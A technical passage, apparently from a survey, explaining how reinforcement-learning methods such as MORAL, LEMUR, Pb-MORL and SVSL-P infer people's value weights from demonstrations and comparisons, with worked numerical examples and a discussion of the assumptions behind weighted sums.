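In step 3, the agent needs only the average weights, because averaging the weighted sums gives the same reward as averaging the weights first. MORAL trains a single policy for one judge, whereas the usual multi-objective approach trains the whole convex coverage set of policies and lets the user pick one.

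### How one answer changes the weights

To learn from an answer, MORAL needs to know how likely a judge with given weights would be to give it. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If $V(\tau)$ is the list of totals for trajectory $\tau$, a judge with weights $w$ prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot V(\tau_i))}{\exp(w \cdot V(\tau_i)) + \exp(w \cdot V(\tau_j))}.$$

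This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from. By Bayes' rule, each candidate's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a judge with those weights would have given the observed answer:

$$P(w \mid i \succ j) \propto P(w)\,P(i \succ j \mid w).$$

In an example update with invented numbers, one expert helps people, the other cleans streets, and only three sets of weights are possible. The first trajectory totals 3 on the helper's reward and 1 on the cleaner's, and the second totals 1 and 2, so the difference is (2, −1). With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the first trajectory scores 1.4 more than the second, so a judge with those weights prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$, or about 80%. In this example, the judge does prefer the first trajectory.

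| Weights (helper, cleaner) | Probability before | Chance of this answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 33.3% | 80.2% | 43.9% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 33.3% | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 33.3% | 40.1% | 22.0% |

The average weight on the helper rises from 0.50 to 0.57, and the agent trains on the new average until the next question. The third candidate remains possible because a judge with those weights would still give this answer two times in five.

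The size of the update depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the totals were a tenth as large, the same answer would raise the helper's average weight only to 0.51. The scale has the same effect as the sharpness $\beta$ in the maximum-entropy model, since large rewards imply a judge who rarely errs. Peschl warns that if the scale is too large, a few early answers can nearly eliminate weights that later turn out to be right, and suggests an extra multiplier to control the speed of learning.

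Real weights vary continuously, so MORAL represents the distribution by a sample. A random walk through the possible weights, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, spends more time where the probability is higher. For this sampling, Peschl and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry formula with a simpler one,

$$\hat P(i \succ j \mid w) = \min\left(1, \exp\left(w \cdot (V(\tau_i) - V(\tau_j))\right)\right).$$

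All weights that agree with the answer now count equally, and weights that disagree lose probability according to how strongly they disagree. In the example, the first two candidates would both end at 37%, and the helper's average weight would rise to 0.54. The simpler formula ignores some of the information in an answer, because it does not favour weights under which the preferred trajectory wins by a wide margin.

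### Choosing the question

Some questions reveal more about the weights than others. MORAL gives each pair of trajectories the score

$$\min\left(\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(i \succ j \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(j \succ i \mid w)]\right).$$

Each term is the share of the distribution that one of the two possible answers would remove. The score is the smaller term, so either answer removes at least that much. In the example, the average chance that the judge prefers the first trajectory is 61%, so that answer would remove 39% of the distribution, the opposite answer would remove 61%, and the score is 0.39. A pair with a difference of (2, −2) would score 0.5, the maximum, because both answers are equally likely.

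Two identical trajectories also score 0.5. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that such a pair is always among the best possible questions under a rule of this type, even though the answer reveals nothing. They concluded that the rule works in practice because search algorithms usually fail to find its optimum. Nearly identical pairs cause trouble too. In one of their examples, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

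Their alternative is to choose the question with the largest information gain:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(\text{answer} \mid w)].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is low when the person would find the question easy whatever their weights. The table compares the two rules for the three candidates above, before the person has given any answers.

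| Difference between trajectories | MORAL's score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| (2, −2) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| (10, −10) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

MORAL's rule can't distinguish the useless question in the first row from the excellent one in the last. Information gain ranks the last question higher because two of the three candidate judges would be almost certain of their answers to it.

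Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people, 15 with two simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour based on the weights learned from those questions. The advantage depends on a good model of human error, since the information-gain rule uses that model to predict which questions are easy. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), repeats the result about identical trajectories for robots that learn from demonstrations as well as comparisons.

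MORAL avoids the worst of this problem because it searches only among pairs of trajectories that the agent produced, which are seldom identical. If its scoring rule used the simpler formula from the sampling step, identical trajectories would score 0 because neither answer would remove anything.

Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a burden, such as the user's time, and prove that the robot should stop asking when no question is worth its burden. According to *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), the dominant methods in its field stop when all the remaining weights lead to the same solution. This rule is sensible for making a single decision, but it leaves a region of possible weights, just as a consistent driver's choice of route does, so the result may not describe the person's priorities.

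### A compromise between distributions

As in maximum-entropy IRL, each expert's reward defines a probability distribution over trajectories. MORAL aims for the policy that is best for the weighted reward. Peschl and colleagues proved that, when the weights sum to one, this policy's distribution over trajectories has the smallest weighted average distance from the experts' distributions. Distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the agent's trajectories, of the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the expert's. The theorem applies to the rewards before normalization and to an agent that is also rewarded for varied behaviour.

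This kind of compromise differs from imitating the experts in turn. Suppose a deterministic task has three possible trajectories. The helper spends the whole episode helping people 69% of the time, does some helping and some cleaning 30% of the time, and only cleans 1% of the time. The cleaner has the same percentages in reverse. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whom to imitate would do some of each 30% of the time. With equal weights, the closest distribution is proportional to the square root of the product of the experts' probabilities, so the agent does some of each 64% of the time. This distance heavily penalises behaviour that one expert almost never shows, even if the other shows it often.

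Peschl also concluded that norms shared by all the experts constrain the agent, whatever weights the judge's answers produce. If every expert's distribution gives a low enough probability to some set of trajectories, the agent will almost never follow them.

### Saving people in Emergency

The first test used Emergency, the simulation in which the agent earns its task reward at a fire extinguisher while six lost people need help. The simulated judge preferred whichever trajectory saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues that fits a single reward network to comparisons. The results are averages of three runs.

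| | MORAL | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Steps at the extinguisher | 40.08 | 12.32 |
| Training steps | 6 million | 12 million |

MORAL used half of its training steps to learn the reward from demonstrations. The single-reward agent received 40 times as many answers as MORAL and saved almost as many people, but it spent less than a third as long at the extinguisher.

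The difference in the number of comparisons is weak evidence about which way of asking questions is better. MORAL started with a complete task reward and a reward for helping people, so the judge only had to settle the balance between them, while the single-reward method had to learn everything from comparisons. Peschl therefore advises interpreting the result with care, and expects the single-reward method to do better, given enough answers, when norms involve complicated sequences of actions.

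The balance had to be fairly precise. When Peschl set $\lambda$ by hand, a value of about 0.2 gave the desired behaviour, but at 0.15 the agent spent much less time at the extinguisher, and at 0.25 it left some people behind. MORAL needed more than a handful of answers to find the right balance. With 5 questions, the agent mostly just saved people. With 10, it also spent time at the extinguisher, though much less than with 25.

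Peschl also replaced MORAL's chosen questions with random pairs from the agent's experience. In this small environment, random questions worked about as well. The judge had only one ratio to settle, so almost any pair that traded people against time would have helped. When Peschl multiplied the task reward by 10, the chosen questions did better than random ones, but results varied much more between runs. Choosing the questions helped more clearly in the larger Delivery environment, where there was more than one ratio to learn.

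To simulate a careless judge, Peschl replaced up to 30% of the answers with coin tosses, which made up to about 15% of all answers wrong. Average performance did not change significantly, but individual runs became less predictable. With three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. Coin tosses are a mild form of error because they do not favour either side. A judge who consistently overlooked one kind of harm would push the weights in the wrong direction, and asking more questions would not correct the error.

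### Balancing three norms in Delivery

In Delivery, an agent carries packages around a larger grid, where it can also help people and clean street tiles. The three norms are to help people, clean the streets and avoid breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues used two simulated experts, one that helped people and one that cleaned streets. Both avoided vases. The reward vector contained the two learned rewards and a task reward for deliveries.

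The judge in this test had a target ratio between packages delivered, people helped and tiles cleaned, and preferred the trajectory whose proportions came closer to it. Peschl and colleagues trained agents for a range of target ratios, using 25 questions for each. The agents generally ended up close to the ratio their judge wanted, so the same two experts' rewards could produce many different compromises.

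They also tried a hostile judge, who preferred trajectories with more broken vases. The agent still avoided vases. Both learned rewards penalize breaking them, and MORAL doesn't allow negative weights, so the judge's answers couldn't turn the penalty into a reward.

This protection covers only norms that all the experts follow. If the helper had been careless with vases, a hostile judge could have shifted most of the weight to the helper. The same restriction means that an honest judge could not change the weights to remove a bad habit that every expert shared, such as ignoring people in one part of the grid.

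### Judges who do not add up values

The judge in Emergency put people strictly first and the judge in Delivery wanted a particular ratio, so neither decided by a weighted sum. This makes the tests more demanding in one way, because the agents learned what the judges wanted even though MORAL's model of the judge was wrong. It also means there were no true weights to recover.

The ratio judge departs furthest from the model. Suppose the target is equal numbers of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned. One trajectory achieves 1 of each, and another achieves 5 deliveries, 4 people helped and 4 tiles cleaned. The judge prefers the first because its proportions are exactly right. Any weighted sum with non-negative weights scores the second higher because it is better on all three counts, so no such weights can reproduce this judge's preferences in general.

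MORAL probably succeeds anyway because its questions are about the agent's current behaviour. When the agent cleans too little for the judge's taste, the judge tends to pick trajectories with more cleaning, which raises the weight on the cleaner. When it cleans too much, the judge's answers lower that weight. As with a thermostat, the judge can adjust the weights until the result is right without understanding the numbers.

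The strict judge in Emergency is easier to imitate because an episode has a limited number of steps. If the learned reward counts people accurately, any weights that make one person worth more than a whole episode at the extinguisher produce the same ranking of trajectories as this judge. The judge's answers can therefore set a minimum for the weight on people but no maximum.

The good results are thus evidence that a few comparisons can steer an agent towards behaviour that a judge likes in the environment where the judge answers the questions, but not that the weights describe the judge's priorities. Doubling the number of dirty tiles along the agent's path in Delivery could show the difference. The ratio judge would still want the same ratio, but an agent trained on the old weights would probably clean more. The judge would then have to answer new questions, even though their priorities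 had not changed.

### Weaknesses of fixed expert rewards

Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that MORAL can get stuck in a local optimum, where small changes in behaviour don't help although a very different policy would be better. They also note that a reward from adversarial IRL still depends on the policy trained alongside it. The discriminator learned only from steps taken by the expert and that policy, so the reward may be wrong in situations that neither produced. The agent can reach such situations when it later pursues a compromise between experts.

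A later comparison points to the same weakness. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, ran MORAL on simulated robots with two conflicting teachers, one who wanted speed and one who wanted to save energy. On a hopping robot, MORAL's scores peaked midway through training and then declined steadily. They attribute the decline to MORAL never updating the rewards it learns from demonstrations. Their method, LEMUR, learns each teacher's reward from comparisons during training and rescores all past experience whenever the rewards change. Of the methods they tested, it came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards.

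LEMUR trains a set of policies with different weights and lets each stakeholder choose among them, rather than inferring how to weigh one teacher against another. Adikari and colleagues scored LEMUR using the best of its six policies for each teacher, while MORAL had only one policy to serve both. This exaggerates the gap between the methods, but it can't explain why MORAL got worse during training. LEMUR also needs many more answers, 3,900 per teacher by default, though 260 were enough for adequate policies in one task. In a small trial, two of the researchers acted as teachers, and each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes.

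### Newer kinds of question

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the problem that MORAL solves by taking the weights as known and learning the value rewards. In their method, Pb-MORL, the teacher receives a set of weights with each pair of trajectories and says which trajectory is better under those weights. On three benchmark tasks, the resulting agents scored about as well as agents trained on the true rewards, averaged over many weights. In simulations of energy storage and highway driving, they scored higher.

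The teacher was a script that calculated the true weighted sums. Each round of feedback covered 300 pairs under 10 sets of weights, or 3,000 answers. A person would struggle with the number of questions and perhaps even more with their form. We can say which of two drives we prefer much more easily than which one we would prefer if safety counted for 0.37 and speed for 0.63. Mu and colleagues recognize that real teachers may not be as consistent as their theory requires, and propose choosing the questions actively to reduce the burden. Pb-MORL could supply the value rewards that methods for inferring weights take as given, but only if someone can answer such questions reliably.

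Another option is to let people decline to choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets them answer that the first trajectory is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. In its model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between the trajectories on the separate objectives spread more widely. A difference of (2, 2) has no spread, so the first trajectory looks better, while a difference of (2, −2) has a large spread. MORAL's rule scores questions of this second kind highest, so a judge answering them may often have to choose between trajectories they consider incomparable.

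Drago and colleagues argue that such answers are informative because they show where objectives conflict. However, their model has no separate weights. It learns a scale for each objective and adds the objectives up, so a single number combines how much an objective matters with how large its units are. They also prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats all four answers sensibly gives a convex fitting problem. The search for the best fit can therefore stop at a poor solution. The standard Bradley-Terry model with known value rewards avoids this problem.

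Bayesian updating from choices does not require a weighted sum either. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) places the weights inside a Chebyshev function, a non-linear score that can select any Pareto-optimal option. With suitable weights, it could select route 3 from the driving example, which no weighted sum can select.

Researchers are also applying active questioning to language models. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) presents a method that chooses which pair of responses to show and which objective to compare them on, then uses the answers to train the model. The paper describes AMPLe, a 2025 method by Oh and colleagues, as the closest earlier work. AMPLe, which is closer to MORAL's purpose, infers an individual user's weights from comparisons and uses them to personalize responses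 without retraining the model.

All these methods start from scratch with each new person. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead assumes that people's priorities fall into a few types. Some of its questions are meant to identify a person's type and others to refine the weights within that type, and a hybrid rule balances the two aims.

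## Learning weights for many people at once

The simplest way to learn weights from many people is to pool their demonstrations and fit one set of weights. This works if people differ only by small errors, but if they have different priorities, the fitted weights don't describe any of them.

### The average of two drivers

Suppose two drivers use the roads from the earlier examples, and each always takes the route that scores best by their own weights. A hurried driver puts 0.9 on efficiency and 0.1 on sustainability, and takes route 1. A frugal driver has these weights reversed and takes route 2. If they drive equally often, each route makes up half of the pooled record. The maximum-entropy model predicts an even split only when the routes score equally, so the fitted efficiency weight is 8/11, or about 0.73. Neither driver has this weight, and it also differs from the average of their efficiency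 weights, 0.5.

Now a ring road opens that totals −1.9 on efficiency and −1.5 on sustainability. The table shows how each option scores.

| | Hurried driver | Frugal driver | Pooled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | −1.82 | −1.98 | −1.85 |
| Route 2 | −2.01 | −1.29 | −1.85 |
| Ring road | −1.86 | −1.54 | −1.79 |

Software that used the pooled weights would take the ring road, which neither driver would choose. That might be a sensible compromise if they had to share a car, but it is a mistake if the software drives each of them separately.

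More data can make the fit worse. On the other trip, where a faster road gains 0.4 of efficiency and loses 0.5 of sustainability, the hurried driver takes the faster road and the frugal driver doesn't. The pooled record is again an even split, but this time a tie requires an efficiency weight of 5/9. If the weights can take any size, both splits match only if both weights are zero. Those weights describe one person who cares about neither value and chooses at random, even though both drivers have strong and consistent priorities.

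*PrefMoE* addresses the same problem in large datasets of comparisons, where a single reward model has to average incompatible answers. It trains several reward models and learns how to mix them for each trajectory. This can improve predictions, but the models don't correspond to named values, so we can't infer anyone's weights over safety or fairness from the mixture.

### When pooling is harmless

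Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) make the best case for pooling in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. They assume that everyone's weights are noisy copies of one true set, $w_i = w^\star + \eta_i$, and that each teacher acts optimally for their own $w_i$. They justify this with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make mistakes, and people may likewise share moral rules that they apply imperfectly.

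Under this assumption, any method that matches the pooled value totals, including maximum-entropy IRL, scores about as well under the true weights as copying a randomly chosen teacher on each occasion. With three values, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 80,000 teachers to guarantee an error in total reward below 1, when totals can reach about 17. Fewer may be enough in practice.

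Copying a random teacher is close to optimal when the noise is small, but the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of values. A more sophisticated method cannot always do better. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a case with three options where one is best by the true weights, but a third of the teachers choose each option. A different set of true weights would make another option best and produce the same split, so even unlimited data could not determine which option is best.

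They exclude people with "wildly divergent" rewards, such as the two drivers. Whether pooling is acceptable therefore depends on whether disagreement is mostly error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied disagreements between people who rated language model responses. They found that most came from causes such as unclear tasks and differing tastes in response style, and they reject the common assumption that such disagreement is noise.

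### One reward vector, several sets of weights

The usual remedy is to give everyone the same reward vector but let the weights differ. The two drivers agree on how much time and fuel each route takes and differ only in their weights. Everyone's data can help learn the value rewards, while each person's own choices determine their weights.

An observer who has only a few choices from each person can also assign people to groups that share weights. Shah and colleagues do this in the method that also infers forbidden states. Their demonstrations aren't labeled by person, so the method groups trajectories rather than people. It alternates between calculating the probability that each trajectory came from each group and updating each group's weights by the maximum-entropy gradient, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability.

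One trajectory may be weak evidence of which group it came from. Suppose two equally large groups have efficiency weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and choice noise is at the usual level. The probability that a single trip on route 2 came from the group with weight 0.1 is only 60%. If the observer knew that the same person had made ten such trips, the probability would be 98%. A method that treats every trajectory as anonymous cannot use this information.

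Shah and colleagues fitted a one-group model and a two-group model to pooled data from their grass-loving and rock-loving travellers. Over 50 repetitions, the two-group model fitted better, but it made a typical trajectory only about 3% more probable. If each repetition used 20 trajectories, as their main experiment did, the one-group model would have scored better on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, even though the data came from two groups. The user has to choose the number of groups in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that too few groups force different priorities into one distorted reward, and too many split a single set of priorities into duplicates.

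Differences between demonstrators can also be useful. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts with two datasets, each from an expert with different preferences, and gradually generates policies for preferences in between. It then trains a single policy that lets a user specify the preferred mix.

### How many comparisons the weights require

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala ask how many noisy comparisons are enough to recover a set of weights. They assume that the person ranks trajectories by a weighted sum, makes errors according to the Bradley-Terry model, and never compares two trajectories whose value totals differ by more than a fixed amount. The pairs must also vary enough, because if every pair traded time against fuel at the same rate, no number of answers would determine the weights.

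Under these assumptions, recovering $d$ weights to within an error of $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, takes on the order of

$$N = \frac{d \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, and they argue that no method can manage with fewer than the order of $d/\epsilon^2$. Twice as many values need twice as many answers, and halving the error takes four times as many. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the task and the noise, so it describes how the number grows rather than the number itself.

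The published proof of the upper bound has a gap. Its steps bound the squared error in the weights by a quantity that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which would require $1/\epsilon^4$ comparisons instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. However, the fitting problem amounts to logistic regression, and standard theory for logistic regression does support $1/\epsilon^2$ when the pairs are varied enough.

Despite the title, the bound covers only the weights. The regression takes the difference in value totals for each pair as given, so the value rewards must already be known. A further step, finding good policies for every plausible set of weights, requires much more computation. For $d$ values and an error of $\epsilon$, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{d-1}$ policies. Cherukuri and Lala consider their method suitable for up to 20 values. With an error of 0.1 and the constant left out, 20 values would require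 $10^{19}$ policies, compared with 100 for three values.

The method was tested on a simulated thermostat with three temperatures and two objectives, energy efficiency and comfort. The simulated user's weights were (0.3, 0.7), and the average recovered weights were (0.232, 0.768). The total error across both weights was 0.136, barely better than the 0.139 from ordinary logistic regression.

Cherukuri and Lala propose using the theory for language models, where users may weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, but they did not test it on any. Developers would need to score every response separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to keep each user's answers separate. The bound applies to one set of weights, so fitting a thousand users separately takes a thousand times as many comparisons as fitting one. Fitting ten groups instead takes ten times as many, plus enough answers from each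 user to identify their group.

### Learning rewards, groups and a policy together

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) combines a shared reward vector with groups of people. Its algorithm, SVSL-P, learns both from comparisons. Each person compares two trajectories and says which serves each value better and which they prefer overall. For example, someone might say that the first of two car journeys is safer, the second is more comfortable, and the first is better overall. They can also declare a tie.

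They chose comparisons because a reward learned from demonstrations may identify the best trajectories but fail to rank the rest. The separate answers for each value also show what the person thinks about safety before it is weighed against other values.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit a reward vector and a first set of groups to a fixed collection of comparisons, until they agree with at least 85% of the answers on each value and overall.
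2. Let the agent act with the weights of a randomly chosen group, and store its experience.
3. At regular intervals, pick pairs of trajectories from that experience and ask a random selection of people to compare them.
4. Assign each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall answers.
5. Adjust the reward vector and the groups' weights to fit the answers better, and use the new rewards to relabel the stored experience.
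6. Train the policy on the new rewards, and return to step 2.

Step 5 gives priority to the answers about single values. Otherwise, the algorithm could fit an overall preference by changing the safety reward instead of the weight on safety, and the safety reward would gradually stop measuring safety. The algorithm adds a penalty for fitting the answers about a value poorly, and increases this penalty when agreement on that value falls below the best level so far. A function keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one.

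The policy in step 6 takes the weights as an input, so a single network serves every group. The questions in step 3 are about this policy's current behavior, so if it finds a strange way to score well on the learned rewards, people soon see the result and can say it is bad.

Steps 4 and 5 must also determine the number of groups. Suppose a third driver, with an efficiency weight of 2/3, joins the hurried and the frugal one. This driver prefers route 2 to route 1 and the faster road to the slower one. The hurried driver's weights predict only the second preference and the frugal driver's only the first, so either group would misrepresent one of the third driver's two preferences. A third group would fix this, but it would agree with the hurried driver's group on one of the two choices.

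Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off. Representativeness is the share of people's overall comparisons that their own group's weights rank correctly, averaged over people. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. They aim for a low value of

$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}.$$

Conciseness can at most halve this score, so accuracy matters more than having few groups. The algorithm starts with a maximum number of groups, drops empty ones, and merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

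### Results on held-out comparisons

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P on two simulated societies. One has 15 firefighters in a smaller version of the high-rise fire from the single-agent experiment, with 400 states and 5 actions. The other has 28 agents in the Multivalued Car task, where a car must reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy roads (comfort).

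They compared it with two alternatives. The first, Mu and colleagues' Pb-MORL, learns rewards from answers under many weights. It does not form groups, so the researchers gave each agent whichever of 15 or 28 evenly spaced sets of weights best predicted its answers. The second is the researchers' own earlier algorithm, which learns rewards and groups from the fixed comparisons alone, without questions about the agent's behaviour.

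The table shows averages over ten runs. Representativeness is measured on comparisons that were not used in training. The shortfall is the largest loss, across all weights, from using the groups' policies instead of the best policies in a reference set.

| | Firefighters: representativeness | Firefighters: shortfall | Car: representativeness | Car: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.17 | 0.908 | 1.52 |
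| Pb-MORL | 0.922 | 1.24 | 0.890 | 1.78 |
| Without online questions | 0.915 | 46.65 | 0.771 | 18.56 |

SVSL-P predicts the agents' answers best in both tasks, though its lead over Pb-MORL in the car task is small. Without fresh questions (bottom row), the algorithm still predicted 91.5% of held-out answers in Firefighters, but its policies were useless. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and a pointless action such as evacuating an empty building loses 1 point on each value. A shortfall of 46.65 therefore suggests that the agent repeats pointless actions almost to the end. The fixed comparisons probably contained few trajectories like that, so the learned rewards were hardly trained to rank them.

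The groups were less exact than the predictions. In Firefighters, SVSL-P found four or five groups for five true sets of weights, but sometimes two groups with different weights led to the same policy. On average, 47% of the groups' weights produced a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, and the others came close. In the car task, SVSL-P used four to six groups for 14 true sets of weights.

Even when representativeness is high, a weight may not apply to the value it is named after. In the car task, the overall predictions were 91% correct, but the learned comfort reward agreed with the agents' own answers about comfort on only 75% of held-out pairs. A group's weight on comfort is therefore applied to a reward that often does not match comfort as the agents judge it. The researchers also did not measure how far the groups' weights were from their members' true weights, so the results are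 better evidence about predicted choices and learned policies than about recovered priorities.

The simulation also guaranteed two of the method's assumptions. The researchers first computed the policies on the convex part of the Pareto front, then gave the agents weights that lead to those policies. Every agent therefore ranked trajectories by a weighted sum, as the method assumes. All agents shared one true reward vector. The groups were also built in, since the researchers gave each set of weights to three firefighters or two car agents.

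The algorithm asks far more questions than people could answer. With the published settings, it asks for comparisons 400 times in Firefighters, each time showing 300 pairs to 11 agents. That comes to 88,000 pairs per agent, with three answers for each pair. At the pace of the two researchers who acted as teachers for LEMUR, one person would need about 660 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that their questions are easier than Pb-MORL's, because people answer only for themselves, not for hypothetical weights. They list reducing the number of questions as future work.

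*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version of the grouping method to data on people's real choices between train journeys, and examined whether the groups reflected the purpose of a trip, such as shopping or business. Each choice is a single decision, so the method does not have to learn a policy or predict behaviour over many steps.

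### When people mean different things by a value

Like the single-agent method, SVSL-P assumes that people understand each value in nearly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field with such a consensus. In their 2025 paper, they draw on sociology to argue that people who grow up in the same society absorb a common understanding of its values, even if each person later decides which ones to endorse.

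Where this consensus is missing, the recovered weights can be badly wrong. Suppose two drivers both give efficiency and sustainability equal weight. The first takes sustainability to mean burning less fuel, and chooses route 2 because it is greener by that measure. The second takes it to mean sparing wildlife, and the highway on route 2 runs through a nature reserve. This driver scores route 1 at −1.2 on sustainability and route 2 at −2.0, and so takes route 1. An observer who measures sustainability by fuel will conclude that the second driver's efficiency weight is at least 8/11, even though this driver weights the two values equally.

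Questions about single values can expose the problem, which is an advantage over demonstrations. The two drivers give opposite answers when asked which route is more sustainable. But a shared reward still has to fit both answers. If the society is evenly divided, the best fit rates the routes as about equally sustainable, which neither side believes. If 80% of people think of fuel, the reward will mostly reflect their view. The other 20% will then tend to receive low sustainability weights, and software that acts for them will neglect the wildlife they want to protect.

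Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure agreement by coherence, the share of people's answers about a value that the learned reward reproduces. Low coherence could mean that people disagree about what the value means, but it can also mean that the algorithm has learned the reward badly. In the car task, the comfort reward reached only 75% even though all the agents meant exactly the same thing by comfort. Comparing people's answers to the same pair directly, without a learned reward, would distinguish the two explanations.

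Two people may read an unclear request differently, as in many of the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, and so prefer different responses even if they define helpfulness in the same way and value it equally. A model in which only the weights can vary has to attribute this disagreement to different priorities as well.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, take a less rigid approach. Their method, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, infers a separate reward vector for each expert from demonstrations and penalizes differences between the vectors. They call the result reward consensus and say it lets the agent adapt to preferences that no demonstrator had. A second network predicts the preferences behind unlabeled demonstrations. Yang and colleagues report that the method approaches the experts' performance when every demonstration is labeled and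 remains competitive when labels are few and noisy.

The penalty also keeps the weights comparable, because without it each expert's rewards could have their own units. A very strong penalty brings back the shared reward vector and its problems. With a moderate penalty, part of any real difference in meaning will still end up in the weights, and we cannot tell how much from the demonstrations alone.

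Where the disagreement is clear, an observer can instead split the value. Replacing sustainability with separate rewards for fuel and wildlife would let each driver keep their own understanding, with a weight of zero on the part they don't have in mind. But a longer list of values takes more comparisons to learn, and if the two rewards usually fall together, the observer will have another pair of weights that are hard to distinguish by watching behaviour.

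## What a weighted sum assumes about trade-offs between values

Splitting sustainability into fuel and wildlife corrects the list of values, but the method still multiplies each value total by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This restricts the priorities it can represent. Decision analysts, who study choices between options that differ in several respects, or "attributes", have examined these restrictions since the 1960s. Most of their results apply directly to value totals.

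### Additive and linear utility

Decision analysts usually begin with a weaker model than the weighted sum. A person's utility is additive if

$$U(x) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n),$$

where $x_i$ is the amount of value $i$ and the function $v_i$ converts that amount into a score. These functions can curve, so the first unit of safety may add more than the tenth. The weighted sum is the linear special case $v_i(x_i) = w_i x_i$, in which every unit adds the same.

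Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* gives an example that additive utility can represent but a weighted sum cannot. A person prefers 3 pairs of trousers to 3 jackets, but prefers 3 of each to 6 pairs of trousers. In a weighted sum, the first preference requires a higher weight on trousers and the second a higher weight on jackets, so no weights fit both. Additive utility fits both if, for example, jackets score the square root of their number and trousers score 1.1 times the square root of theirs. Then 3 pairs of trousers score 1.91 and 3 jackets score 1.73, while 3 of each score 3.64 and 6 pairs of trousers score 2.69.

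In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved when additive utility can represent a person's preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the result for people who can compare any two options and whose preferences are never circular. If at least three values matter to such a person, additive utility represents their preferences exactly when those preferences are strongly separable, meaning that their ranking of two options never depends on the values on which the options are equal. With only two values, a further condition is necessary.

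Linear utility also requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both options gain the same amount of any value. The trousers example breaks this rule, because adding 3 pairs of trousers to both options in the first comparison produces the second, where the preference is reversed.

Preferences can be additive even when a person doesn't seem to be adding. Someone who judges options by safety multiplied by comfort ranks them in the same order as someone who adds the logarithms of the two, as long as both amounts are positive. But logarithms are not linear, so a weighted sum of the original amounts misrepresents the preferences of someone who multiplies, too.

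### A weight is an exchange rate

In a weighted sum, $w_1/w_2$ is the number of units of value 2 that make up for losing one unit of value 1. Keeney (2002) calls this a value trade-off in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*. The ratio depends on the units, so halving the unit of efficiency changes the driver's weights from (2, 1) to (1, 1).

Analysts often rescale each value so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Between routes 1 and 2, efficiency varies by 0.3 and sustainability by 0.8. Rescaling changes the driver's weights from 2 to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for efficiency and from 1 to 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for sustainability, or 0.43 and 0.57 when they sum to one. The driver who "cares twice as much about efficiency" now has the larger weight on sustainability, and both sets of weights are correct on their own scales. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a critical mistake to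 assess weights by asking people which attribute is more important, because the question doesn't specify units or amounts.

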